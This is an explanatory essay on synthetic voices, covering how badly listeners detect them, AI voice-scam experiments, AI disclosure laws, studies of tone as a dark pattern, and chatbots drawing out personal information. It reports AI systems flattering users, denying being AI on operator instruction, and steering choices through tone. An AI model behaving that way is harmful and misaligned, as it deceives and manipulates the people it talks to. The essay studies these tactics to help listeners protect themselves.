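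People struggle to recognise machine voices partly because they listen for the wrong things. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans sixteen short clips in the style of scam calls, half of them synthetic. Participants took hesitation, "um" and strong emotion as signs of a person, and a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine. But the synthetic clips had hesitations too, and some of the human speakers sounded flat. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight synthetic clips and five of the eight human ones. Overall, 37.5% of the answers were correct. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, which is a little harsh because they counted "unsure" answers as mistakes.

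Ivory and colleagues asked their listeners which features they had used. Those who relied on inflection called more voices real but were no more accurate. Those who paid attention to breathing did slightly better, but the clips came from experiments by Lavan and colleagues, who had edited out the breaths, so this result is not good evidence that listening for breaths helps.

Listeners are also no more likely to be right when they feel sure. Ivory and colleagues calculated how well each person's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means confidence carries no information. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices.

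When people try harder to catch fakes, they also stop believing real voices. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021 and found that the hit rate had hardly changed, but the false-alarm rate had risen from 27% to 36%. They read this as growing distrust of authentic speech. That may be right, but the real recordings differed between the two years, and the quality of the fakes also matters. Lavan and colleagues' listeners called the same forty real voices human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic synthetic voices, and 62% of the time when they were mixed with clones. Good fakes make listeners doubt real voices even when their general attitude to recordings hasn't changed.

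### What happens when the call is a scam

Voice phishing is a scam in which a caller talks someone into handing over money or information. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested it on 4,100 American adults using six voice models, with human callers for comparison. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one call and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The calls used five stories, ranging from a routine problem with a credit card to a sister in distress.

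On average, 16.5% of people said they would comply with an AI caller or were unsure. The rate depended heavily on the story. Few people were persuaded by one about a problem with a card or an email account, while the odds of complying were about three times as high for a donation request. The cloned voice of a sister in trouble had the highest rate, at 36%. Human callers got 33% with the donation story and 24% with one about a grandmother and the police. The more natural AI voices did as well as the human callers in many comparisons and occasionally did better.

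Participants recognised the AI callers about 70% of the time but the human callers only 24 to 46% of the time, so they usually mistook a real person for a machine. They had become suspicious of the call and attributed their suspicion to the voice. People who often used AI were no better at this than people who never did. In Li and colleagues' study of ordinary conversations, however, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Experience may help in a relaxed conversation but not when the caller's story is alarming.

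The best predictor of whether people said they would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought it was an AI. But the same people rated the caller and reported what they would do, and anyone inclined to send the money would naturally describe the caller as persuasive. They were also imagining their response to a recording, with no money at stake and nobody waiting on the line. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that recognising an AI voice protects people, as many of them could suspect a machine and still find its story convincing.

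### Checks that do not depend on the ear

The safest response to any unexpected request for money, codes or personal details is to hang up and ring back on a number the listener already has. This can be the number on the back of a bank card or one saved in the phone's contacts, but not one the caller gives out or the one on the display, which callers can fake. Ringing back works against both a perfect clone and a human impostor, since neither can answer the real person's phone. On some landlines a caller can keep the line open for a while after the other person hangs up, so ringing back from a different phone is better. In Britain, dialling 159 connects people to most large banks.

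The FBI has advised families since 2024 to agree on a secret word. The person who answers the phone should ask for the word and never offer it, and it should not be the name of a pet that appears on the family's social media. Someone in a real emergency, such as a car crash, may well forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to ring back rather than proof of fraud.

Both checks take a few minutes, and scammers try to deny the listener that time. If a caller says that there is no time to ring back, or that nobody else must know, that is a warning sign however the voice sounds. A customer can still reach a real bank ten minutes later. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied even though they had said they were suspicious. It therefore helps to decide on a rule in advance, such as "I never pay anyone who rang me", instead of relying on doubt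 to end the call.

No trial has measured how much money any of these habits saves. The case for them is that they work the same way however good the voices become.

Asking "are you an AI?" is easy and sometimes works. Li and colleagues had to discard conversations in which the system mentioned being an AI, which they found systems often did unprompted. A yes is believable, but a no is very weak evidence because an operator can instruct a system not to mention that it is an AI.

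### What companies must tell the listener

Governments have begun to require AI notices so that people don't have to guess whether a voice is a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems for talking directly with people to make sure those people know they are talking to an AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines' examples of systems covered include voice assistants, companion devices and AI agents, while simple rule-based answering systems are not covered.

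The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, caused some confusion about the dates. It postponed only one part of Article 50, the duty to mark synthetic audio, images and text so that software can detect them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, states that the delay did not affect the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the marking duty covers systems that were on the market before 2 August. A person on the phone cannot hear a machine-readable mark, so they have to rely on the notice.

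According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the notice must be clear and must come by the first interaction at the latest. No notice is needed if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. This exception may well cover a smart speaker that answers to "Alexa", but it would be hard to apply to an AI caller with a natural voice, because people are bad at recognising AI voices by ear. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 50 means.

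California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can sustain a humanlike relationship with the user. Operators must give clear notice that the system is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise believe they were talking to a human. If they know the user is a minor, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours and suggest a break. The law excludes customer service bots, as well as stand-alone voice assistant speakers that don't build a relationship over time or tend to provoke emotional responses.

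The main American rules for phone calls come from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on robocalls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under that law. Callers who use one generally need the person's consent in advance, with exceptions such as some non-commercial calls to landlines. They must also state at the start of the message which business or person is responsible for the call. The ruling did not require them to say that the voice is artificial, but the commission proposed a separate rule later in 2024 that would. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, judges in private lawsuits have been free to disagree with the commission's reading of the law.

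Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required an audible sign in synthetic speech that could mislead people, either a spoken notice or a pattern of tones. The standard pattern is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Draft rules on human-like AI services, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025, would also require providers to remind users prominently that they are talking with an AI, remind them again if they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

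The American rule on calls is the only one of these that addresses who gains. In Europe, a shop's AI caller can satisfy Article 50 by saying that it is an AI, without telling the listener who earns a commission on the sale.

### Whether being told makes a difference

The best direct test of an AI notice used text, so it does not show what a notice does in a spoken conversation. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues describe it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They tested ways of making people more favourable to immigration, using 5,150 participants. Some exchanged typed messages with a chatbot that posed as a human, and others with one that said it was an AI. A third group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and a fourth watched an unrelated video.

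Both chatbots changed people's opinions as much with the notice as without it, and there was still no difference five weeks later. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, cautions that people who knew they were talking to an AI for a scientific study may have thought it more neutral than they would outside one. A chatbot working openly for a campaign might meet more resistance. Participants also had only one conversation, with a 2024 model, so the study did not test notices that people hear repeatedly.

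The result fits the original politeness experiments, in which people treated a machine socially even though they knew it was one. A notice corrects a false belief about who is speaking, but if people are persuaded mostly by the arguments, those remain as strong as before. The notice could even make people less guarded, because they tend to argue less with a partner they believe is an AI.

Notices do affect what people think of whoever is behind the machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The description mentioned either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and said the aim was either to inform people or to change their minds. Nobody heard a voice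 or had a conversation.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI version a little over half a point less acceptable than the human one (effect size d of about 0.4). They thought worse of the organisation by a similar amount and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, but they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. Disapproval may therefore not stop people from talking to an AI caller, although what they say about an imagined conversation is weak evidence of what they would do in a real call.

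In the same experiment, learning that the campaign used an AI made the outreach feel slightly more threatening to people's freedom to decide for themselves, by 0.19 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain. Learning that the campaign was trying to change their minds raised the same score by 0.87 and 0.79. Both facts had about the same effect on how acceptable people found the outreach. The comparison is rough, but if a notice is meant to put people on their guard, "this call is trying to change your vote" would probably do more than "this call uses AI". No law on AI notices requires a statement like that, and the experiment did not test whether the extra wariness would make people harder to persuade.

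### Should machines sound like machines?

A spoken notice lasts two seconds, and someone who joins the call late will miss it. In 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that every talking AI should pass its voice through a ring modulator, an effect that multiplies the sound by a low, steady tone. Television producers used it decades ago to give actors robot voices, most famously for the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. The effect needs little computing power, works in real time, and leaves the words easy to understand. Listeners would hear throughout the conversation that they were talking to a machine, without having to train their ears.

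Criminals would leave the effect out. Schneier and Raghavan's proposal is meant for companies that follow rules, and it would still identify the many lawful AI callers. But it could make the remaining calls more dangerous. If people came to expect every machine to buzz, they would tend to assume that a voice without the buzz was human, which would help a scammer with a good voice clone.

It could also hurt people who depend on synthetic speech. Lavan and colleagues mention patients who have lost their voice and speak through a device, sometimes with a clone of their old voice. A rule would have to exempt them, because the words are their own, and somebody would have to decide which other uses deserve an exemption. Companies would complain, with some justification, that an hour of an audiobook in a buzzing voice is unpleasant.

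Sounding like a machine may not reduce a voice's influence. In the Dutch recipe experiment, a robotic voice made the assistant seem less human than text did, but the advertised brands did equally well. Lavan and colleagues asked people to rate voices before telling them that some were synthetic. The generic AI voices sounded less real than the human ones, yet people rated them slightly more trustworthy, at 58 out of 100 compared with 54, and considerably more dominant. Neither experiment used a ring modulator, which is far more conspicuous. The proposal would very likely tell people that they are talking to a machine, but there is little reason to expect it to make them much harder to persuade. It therefore makes most sense for AI callers, because listeners may not know that the caller is a machine, and least for a kitchen assistant, which everybody already knows is one.

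### Working out who gains

To find out whose interests a voice serves, a listener can start by asking which company runs it and how that company makes money. Amazon, which runs the kitchen assistant, may make money in several ways. It sells kettles, charges other sellers to sell theirs on its site, and sells them advertising. It also includes its newer assistant, Alexa+, in its Prime membership, which encourages people to shop at Amazon. When Alexa recommends kettles sold on Amazon, the company can therefore profit whichever one the person picks, and it has little reason to mention that a shop down the road has the same model for £38.

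Advertising in assistants does not always sound like advertising. One morning in March 2017, Google's smart speaker told some users about the weather and their commute, then added that Disney's new *Beauty and the Beast* was opening that day. Google said this wasn't an ad. In 2022 Amazon announced a feature that let brands write answers to shoppers' questions, such as how to get pet hair out of a carpet. Alexa could then give the answer with the brand's name attached. The answer may be good, but it comes from a company that sells products for carpets.

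The newer assistants are moving the same way. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that longer conversations with Alexa+ would create opportunities for advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for people on the free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers' content. On a screen, people can see where an answer ends and an ad begins, but in speech the label is just another word, and a listener comparing several kettles may forget which one was sponsored.

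A listener shopping for a £45 kettle can ask the assistant whether anyone paid for its recommendation and what else it considered. The reply may be useful, but a language model doesn't necessarily have access to its operator's contracts, so a confident "no" is weak evidence. The listener can check more reliably by opening the companion app, where a label such as "sponsored" stays on the screen, or by looking up the kettle on a site that earns nothing from the operator. This takes two minutes for a kettle, but a mortgage or a medicine is worth much more time.

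A company funded by monthly subscriptions earns nothing when a user buys a kettle, so it has less reason to push one. But it loses money when a customer leaves, so it gains from a voice that people enjoy and return to, and agreeing with them is an easy way to provide one. This interest is strongest for companion systems sold by subscription, because companionship is the whole product. Free services that sell advertising also gain from longer conversations, because they can show more ads. The advice to doubt therefore depends on who pays. From a retailer's assistant it is "buy this one", while from a subscription service it is more likely to be "you were right to be angry with your sister", or anything else that keeps the conversation pleasant.

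Callers are harder to trace because they choose what to say about themselves. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, was behind the call and had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges. Even voters who could tell that the voice was synthetic could not have learned from it who had paid for the recording or why.

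Lawful campaigns also have a growing reason to use AI. Hedrih reports an estimate from Chen and colleagues that persuading people by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with about $100 by traditional means. The figures come from text-based simulations, and the researchers found that traditional methods still reach more people because few voters will chat with a campaign's bot. A phone call partly avoids that problem because people still answer their phones.

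Someone who gets such a call can ask which organisation is calling, who is paying for the call and what the caller wants them to do. A caller with an honest interest can answer these questions in a sentence, and in the United States a caller using an artificial voice must name the responsible party anyway. If the answers are vague, the listener can look up the organisation and ring it. In the case of the woman with the kettle, ringing the shop on its own number will show whether she works there and whether the price really goes up tonight.

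## How tone of voice sways choices

An AI kitchen assistant describing a kettle can say "this one boils a litre in under three minutes" slowly and in a low voice, or quickly and brightly. The claim is the same, but someone who hears the slow version may feel surer of it. To correct for this effect, a listener first has to notice the tone of voice separately from the claim.

Tone of voice is a poor guide to whether a person is reliable, although people who know a subject often sound as if they do and people who are unsure tend to pause. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research on lying in which listeners trusted some features of speech that were unreliable signs of honesty. Tone is an even weaker guide with a machine, because the operator can pick the voice or tell the model to sound warm or brisk, so a firm, low delivery may have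 nothing to do with how reliable the answer is.

This makes tone a possible dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices that serve the designer rather than the user. On a website, a dark pattern might be a pale grey "cancel" button on a white background. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work on dark patterns in voice mostly dealt with what a system says. They wanted to know what happens when a company changes how the system says it.

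### Five tones and three aims

The main experiment had 36 Chinese participants with an average age of 22.6. Each person used a website that played a synthetic female voice speaking Mandarin, and responded by clicking an option or dragging a slider. Half of the tasks involved shopping. The other half involved answers to questions about politics, the climate and health, and the researchers had checked that the claims they wanted people to accept were false.

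In both settings, the voice was used to emphasise, persuade or weaken. Emphasising meant getting people to pick a particular option, such as a product or a false statement. Persuading meant getting them to buy quickly or to trust a false claim with little thought. Weakening meant getting them to overlook or play down something, such as a reason to return a product or leave a bad review.

The researchers built five tones for these aims. Each person heard neutral speech, a normal version of a tone and an exaggerated one.

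| Tone | How it was meant to sound | Aims it served |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Slow and low, with a few well-timed pauses | Emphasising |
| Friendliness | Moderate pace, slightly higher pitch, relaxed pauses | All three |
| Emotion | Moderate pace, varied pitch, pauses placed for effect | All three |
| Urgency | Fast and slightly high, with short pauses | Persuading |
| Hesitation | Slow, with frequent pauses | Weakening |

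These descriptions are a useful start for a listener, but no single feature is enough to identify a tone. In Zhang and colleagues' recordings, the normal friendly voice was lower in pitch than the neutral one, and the normal urgent voice produced slightly fewer sounds per second. In a separate test, 24 listeners still picked the right label from a list of six 72% of the time. They could hardly tell normal from exaggerated versions, getting this right 56% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

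Authority had the largest effect on what people picked. In question-answering, 22.7% chose the target when the voice was neutral and 77.3% when it sounded authoritative. In shopping, the share rose from 2.9% with a neutral voice to 35.3% with normal authority and 61.7% with exaggerated authority. An emotional voice had about the same effect as an authoritative one in question-answering, raising the share from 27.2% to 81.8%. A friendly voice raised it from 34.8% to 55.9%.

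### How 59 points become 2,000 per cent

The largest effect in the paper's abstract is +2,027.6%, for exaggerated authority in shopping. There are two ways to calculate this effect.

In shopping, authority raised the target product's share of choices from 2.9% to 61.7%. That is a rise of 58.8 percentage points, or about 59 more choices in every hundred. It is also a relative increase of 2,027.6% (58.8 ÷ 2.9), but that figure depends heavily on the starting share. In question-answering, authority raised the share by 54.6 points, nearly as much as in shopping, but the relative increase is only 240.5% because the share started at 22.7%.

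When the starting figure is very low, one person's choice can also greatly change the percentage increase. The three shopping percentages are consistent with 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If one more person had picked the target after hearing the neutral voice, the increase would have been about 950%, less than half the published figure, while the change in percentage points would have fallen from about 59 to 56. A claim that a new voice raised sales by 2,000% is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many people were buying before.

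### How far to trust the result

A change of more than fifty points in both settings is too large to explain by chance, even with so few people. This is good evidence that tone can sway a choice under these conditions, but we can be much less sure how large the effect would be in an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

The figures for the neutral voice show how much the results varied for reasons other than tone. In question-answering, people chose the target 22.7%, 27.2% or 34.8% of the time with the neutral voice, depending on which tone the researchers compared it with. These three figures should have been closer together in a larger study.

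Some of the effect may also come from the wording, because Zhang and colleagues slightly adjusted the texts to suit each voice. This makes the recordings more realistic, since an authoritative voice would not read out something chatty. Novelty could matter too, as an option may gain attention simply because it sounds unlike what came before. One participant wondered at first whether they had misheard a different voice, and was sure by the second time that there were several.

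The participants were young, were recruited through the researchers' and other participants' contacts, and did not spend their own money on the products. They all spoke Mandarin, in which pitch distinguishes one word from another, so they may attend to pitch differently than English speakers do. Zhang and colleagues tested only female voices and suspect that an authoritative tone would work even better in a male voice. Nobody has shown that these particular tones have the same effects in English.

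The experiment's other measures suggest a much smaller effect. For persuading and weakening, people gave ratings on a seven-point scale, and the largest gain was about 0.6 of a point. In shopping, for instance, an emotional voice raised the intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76. Tone seems to have had more influence on which option people picked than on how much they wanted to buy anything. This makes sense, since someone choosing between unfamiliar products needs some reason to prefer one, and a confident voice provides it, but it doesn't remove a reason for not buying at all, such as not needing a kettle.

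### When the voice overdoes it

Exaggerating the authoritative tone made it more persuasive in shopping but made almost no difference in question-answering, where the share who chose the target stayed at about 76%. Exaggerating other tones often backfired. In shopping, the exaggerated emotional voice lost most of its advantage, and buying intentions fell back to within 4% of the neutral level. Normal urgency raised buying intentions from 3.50 to 3.74, but exaggerated urgency lowered them to 3.24. One participant said the urgent voice was motivating at first, but "when it became too intense, I developed a sense of resistance".

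In question-answering, the wrong tone could reduce trust considerably. Urgency lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85, and friendliness from 4.91 to 4.42. The paper's conclusion lists urgency among the tones that increased compliance in question-answering, which contradicts the paper's results. Several participants said that a friendly or energetic voice made factual information sound like a sales pitch or a short online video. They were interpreting the voice using what they knew about selling, which is called persuasion knowledge.

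A company could turn this reaction to its advantage. When the aim was to weaken trust in information, an emotional voice lowered it from 4.41 to 3.47, and a friendly one from 4.27 to 3.73. An assistant might announce a kettle's safety recall in a cheerful voice, and some listeners would take it less seriously. A listener who only watches for tones that push a product will miss this. In shopping, a friendly voice helped the company more directly. When it tried to talk people out of returning a product, it raised their ratings from 3.29 to 3.85, while a hesitant voice lowered them from 3.23 to 2.88.

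Listeners' dislike of overdone performances gives them some protection, and 20 of the 36 participants strongly disliked false urgency. But that dislike protects them least against a moderate tone that suits the occasion, which is what a competent company would choose. Few participants remarked on the changes in the voice, and those who did considered them a normal part of shopping or news.

### Four thousand phone calls

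A much larger experiment, published in the journal PNAS in 2026, tested whether an AI caller persuades people better with a man's voice or a woman's. The political scientist Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University led it with colleagues there and at Purdue University. As Dolan (2026) describes in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, they recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Half discussed national defence spending and half discussed aid to the poor. Before the call, each person answered three questions about each issue, including whether the government should spend more or less on it.

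The calls were real conversations. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that they lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. GPT-4o wrote the caller's side, asking for the person's opinion and then giving several arguments against it. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI, but the caller did not remind them during the call.

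On average, the calls moved people's opinions towards the side the AI argued for, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Roughly 2,150 people heard each kind of voice, enough that the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about d = 0.09, less than half the size researchers call small. A meaningful overall advantage for either sex is therefore unlikely, at least on these two issues. The experiment used 14 voices, so the result also depends less on the quirks of one recording, a problem in many studies of tone.

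The topic mattered more than the caller's voice. People changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor, and women who took the calls changed theirs somewhat more than men did.

The overall result may have an exception. The researchers' summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, describes "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but none for male voices. Век calls the penalty small and says it comes from an exploratory analysis of subgroups that needs further testing. Век's description is safer, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find a difference somewhere.

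A separate study gives the exception some support. Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, asked people to evaluate assistants that appeared female or male. People found the assistants they saw as very feminine the most credible of all in stereotypically feminine tasks and the least credible in stereotypically masculine ones. The credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task. But the study measured how credible the assistants seemed, and people can find a speaker less credible and still be persuaded by the argument.

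### When tone has room to work

The phone experiment does not refute the one in Mandarin, because Busby and colleagues varied whether a caller sounded like a man or a woman, not whether the caller sounded authoritative or hurried. Their result does show that an obvious feature of a voice can make almost no difference when the caller also gives reasons. In the Mandarin experiment, people had much less information, and many chose between options they had no strong feelings about.

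Research on human politicians fits this explanation. In an online experiment reported in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, voters tended to choose the candidate with the lower-pitched voice when the two were otherwise identical. The experiment also tested how far apart the candidates' policies had to be to cancel out this preference. The bias was stronger in contests between men, but it took a larger policy difference to overcome in contests between women.

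This suggests that tone matters most to somebody choosing between two kettles when they seem about equally good. If they really are equally good, this is also when tone does the least harm. The danger is greater when the kettles differ in ways the assistant has not mentioned, because the listener will feel there is nothing else to base the choice on.

In a longer conversation, a voice AI's manner can also affect how people feel without being the reason they change their minds. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people in Britain, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold one of these positions, but never told it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards the position the model held, and moved more when it argued that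 feminism had not gone far enough. They moved towards that view even when the model had no assigned position.

In nearly every conversation, the model also flattered people or softened its disagreement. This affected how they experienced the conversation but had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved. The result does not prove that flattery is harmless, because almost everyone received it, leaving few people to compare them with. The researchers also looked for it in transcripts, so they measured flattering words but not a flattering tone. Someone who enjoyed the conversation and felt that the AI was on their side may have changed their mind without noticing an argument.

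### Age, warmth and pace

Shopping studies suggest that a voice can sell something without sounding excited. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine using a voice assistant to check reviews of products such as desks and tumblers. Participants heard synthetic voices read reviews of about thirty words. Positive and neutral tones were more persuasive than negative ones, and the voices of middle-aged men and younger women were more persuasive than the other voices.

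The finding about tone is hard to interpret because the researchers never had a cheerful voice read a bad review or a sad voice read a good one. When they compared positive and negative tones, they were also comparing praise with criticism. The more useful finding is probably that a neutral voice was persuasive too, because it means a plain delivery doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.

The researchers made voices sound older or younger by changing their pitch and speed. The more persuasive age was different for men and women, so the finding does not fit a simple rule such as "deeper voices persuade". The researchers had also planned to include older voices, but dropped them because listeners could not reliably tell how old they were meant to be. Designers therefore may not be able to assume that listeners will hear the age they intended.

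Pace can change the effect of other vocal features. In *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026), 580 people heard a voice assistant speak quickly or slowly, with lively or flat intonation. Lively intonation made people feel more drawn to the assistant, but only when it spoke quickly. People who felt more drawn to it also trusted it more and saw it as more human. These findings rest on self-reports, and the experiment did not test whether anyone took the assistant's advice. The result suggests why advice such as "beware of fast talkers" is too simple. A quick voice can sound lively in one exchange and pushy in another, as the Mandarin voice did when its urgency was exaggerated.

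Other experiments reviewed by Pias and colleagues suggest the same. An audible smile increased people's trust in a voice agent during an investment game. In another study, synthetic voices seemed more truthful when they spoke as if in a debate than when they told a story. In emergencies, an urgent tone increased trust. These results are hard to combine into a ranking of tones because the best tone depends on what the listener expects in that situation.

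Human sellers can also succeed without sounding excited. *Audio Mining* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) analysed the voices in video pitches on Kickstarter, a site where people ask the public to fund their projects. Successful pitches tended to have a focused, emotionally stable tone with little sign of stress. This is a correlation, and people with a good project have more reason to sound calm. Still, it gives listeners one more reason to stay alert when a voice sounds calm.

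### Voices that resemble the listener's own

Timbre is the quality that makes two people sound different even when they say the same word at the same pitch and volume. It lets someone recognise a friend on the phone. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, studied whether people are easier to persuade when a speaker's timbre resembles their own. The university's *UC research* (2026) describes the work, which used the kind of software that identifies people by their voices.

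Hyun's team first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Investors were more likely to back people whose voices resembled theirs. But they may also have liked people of their own sex, age or background, who tend to sound like them, so this result alone doesn't show that timbre was the cause.

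The team then studied more than 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns. Hyun told Nautilus, for its article *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, that they could not collect every potential backer's voice, so they compared each speaker with an average voice instead. Campaigns whose speakers sounded closer to the average did better. The university puts the gain at hundreds of dollars per contributor, which seems surprisingly high for crowdfunding. Four experiments with advertisements supported the main idea more directly, since participants trusted voices more when they sounded similar or familiar to them.

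This could matter more for voice AI than for human salespeople, who have to use their own voices. Hyun says that less than ten seconds of speech is enough to analyse a voice, and a kitchen assistant picks up more than that every morning. Its operator could in principle give each household an assistant that sounds a little like them. None of this research shows that any company does so. Hyun told Nautilus that companies may store recordings of customers' voices, but that nobody outside the companies really knows what they do with them.

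A matched voice would be very hard to notice. Listeners can name urgency and cheerfulness, and they have heard both from salespeople, but a voice with a familiar timbre might only seem pleasant or easy to listen to. The best clue may be that a listener likes a new voice at once and can't say why. That is a reason to check what it recommends, although most voices that people like won't have been matched.

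### A listening drill

Just before making a choice, a listener can do a drill that takes about ten seconds. The listener first names the tone in a word or two, such as "hurried", "warm" or "very sure of itself", and then restates the sentence flatly, as if reading it off a receipt. The last step is to ask whether they would still make the same choice if they had only the flat sentence.

Suppose an assistant says of a kettle, in a quick, rising voice, "You'll want to be fast, there are only two left at this price!" The listener can restate this flatly as "The assistant says that two are left at this price." They can still buy the kettle if they had already decided on it, but if they were about to buy it mainly to avoid missing out, they now have a claim to check and can ask themselves whether they wanted a kettle before hearing it.

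A slow, low "This is the one I'd recommend" needs more care because it doesn't obviously sound like pressure. Restating it flatly as "The assistant recommends this one" makes it clear that it contains no reason. The listener can then ask for one. If the answer is that the kettle boils a litre in under three minutes, they can compare that with the other three kettles. The drill should also cover bad news. If a voice mentions a recall or a cancellation fee in a breezy tone, the flat version may sound more serious than the original.

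The drill is inferred from the experiments on tone, and no trial has tested whether people who use it choose better. There is some evidence against relying on its first step, naming the tone, by itself. After the Mandarin experiment, participants named the tones correctly 76% of the time, yet those tones had swayed their choices. They found authority, the most effective tone in shopping, the hardest to name. But they named the tones only after choosing, so the experiment did not test whether naming a tone beforehand helps. The restatement probably matters more than the label, because it gives the listener something to judge apart from the sound.

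The drill could also lead people to overcorrect. An enthusiastic voice may be recommending a good kettle, and someone who rejects the kettle because of the enthusiasm is still being swayed by tone. The drill is a bad idea in an emergency, so a driver should brake at once when the car's voice assistant shouts "brake". There is nearly always time for the drill before a purchase, a donation or a vote.

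Practising on unimportant sentences makes tones of voice easier to recognise. If a voice assistant can vary its delivery, a listener can ask it to read the same line about a kettle first like a newsreader, then like a worried friend, then like a salesman on the last day of a sale. If the app keeps a transcript, the listener can then read the words without the tone.

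## Noticing when a conversation draws out personal information

Someone who asks a kitchen assistant to recommend a light kettle may end up explaining that they broke a wrist in March and now live alone, though the assistant needed neither fact. Telling a system personal information about oneself is called self-disclosure. A system can encourage it by giving itself a human name, paying a compliment, asking a follow-up question, mentioning something about its own day or presenting itself as an expert. People do these things with each other all the time, usually harmlessly, but a company can build them into every conversation its assistant has and keep the answers.

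### When the machine confides first

When one person confides in another, the listener tends to confide something in return. *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ravichander and Black, 2018) lists several explanations from psychology. The listener may feel they owe something in return, may be following a rule of polite conversation, or may take the confidence as a sign of trust. A machine has no private life, so any personal details it shares about one are made up.

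Ravichander and Black tested whether people reveal more about themselves when a program does so first. Their program chatted with people through Amazon's Alexa in American homes. Over three days, 1,507 people each talked to one of two versions, chosen at random. Both asked about the person's day. One also described its own day and told a personal anecdote, while the other said nothing about itself until later, and then only on light subjects such as films. The researchers counted a reply as self-disclosure only if it went beyond what the question required. If the program asked whether anything special was happening that day, "Not really" didn't count, but mentioning taking the dogs to the lake did.

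When the program told a personal anecdote before asking a question, 56.5% of people revealed something in reply, compared with 35.5% when it asked the same question without the anecdote. This is the best evidence that reciprocity works through a voice, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and people were talking in their own homes for fun. The size of the effect is less certain. The analysis left out conversations of three turns or fewer, nearly half of the total, so if the anecdote drove away people who dislike small talk, those who remained would have been more talkative to begin with. Software also did most of the labelling, and in a test it missed about three in ten revealing remarks. The gap was similar in a smaller set of conversations labelled by hand, at 62.6% against 44.4%.

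The people who shared personal details in return did not rate the program noticeably higher than others did, so finding a voice irritating or a bit silly may not stop someone from giving it personal details. Most of what they revealed was trivial, and the experiment doesn't show that a program's anecdotes about itself would get people to discuss sensitive matters such as their debts.

*I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to that question with a text experiment. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan typed to a chatbot almost daily. The chatbot told one group nothing about itself, while its small talk with the other two revealed either a little or a lot about its supposed feelings and experiences. Every other day it asked everyone two sensitive questions, such as whether they had ever experienced abuse. It revealed nothing about itself when asking these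 questions, so any difference between the groups had to carry over from the small talk.

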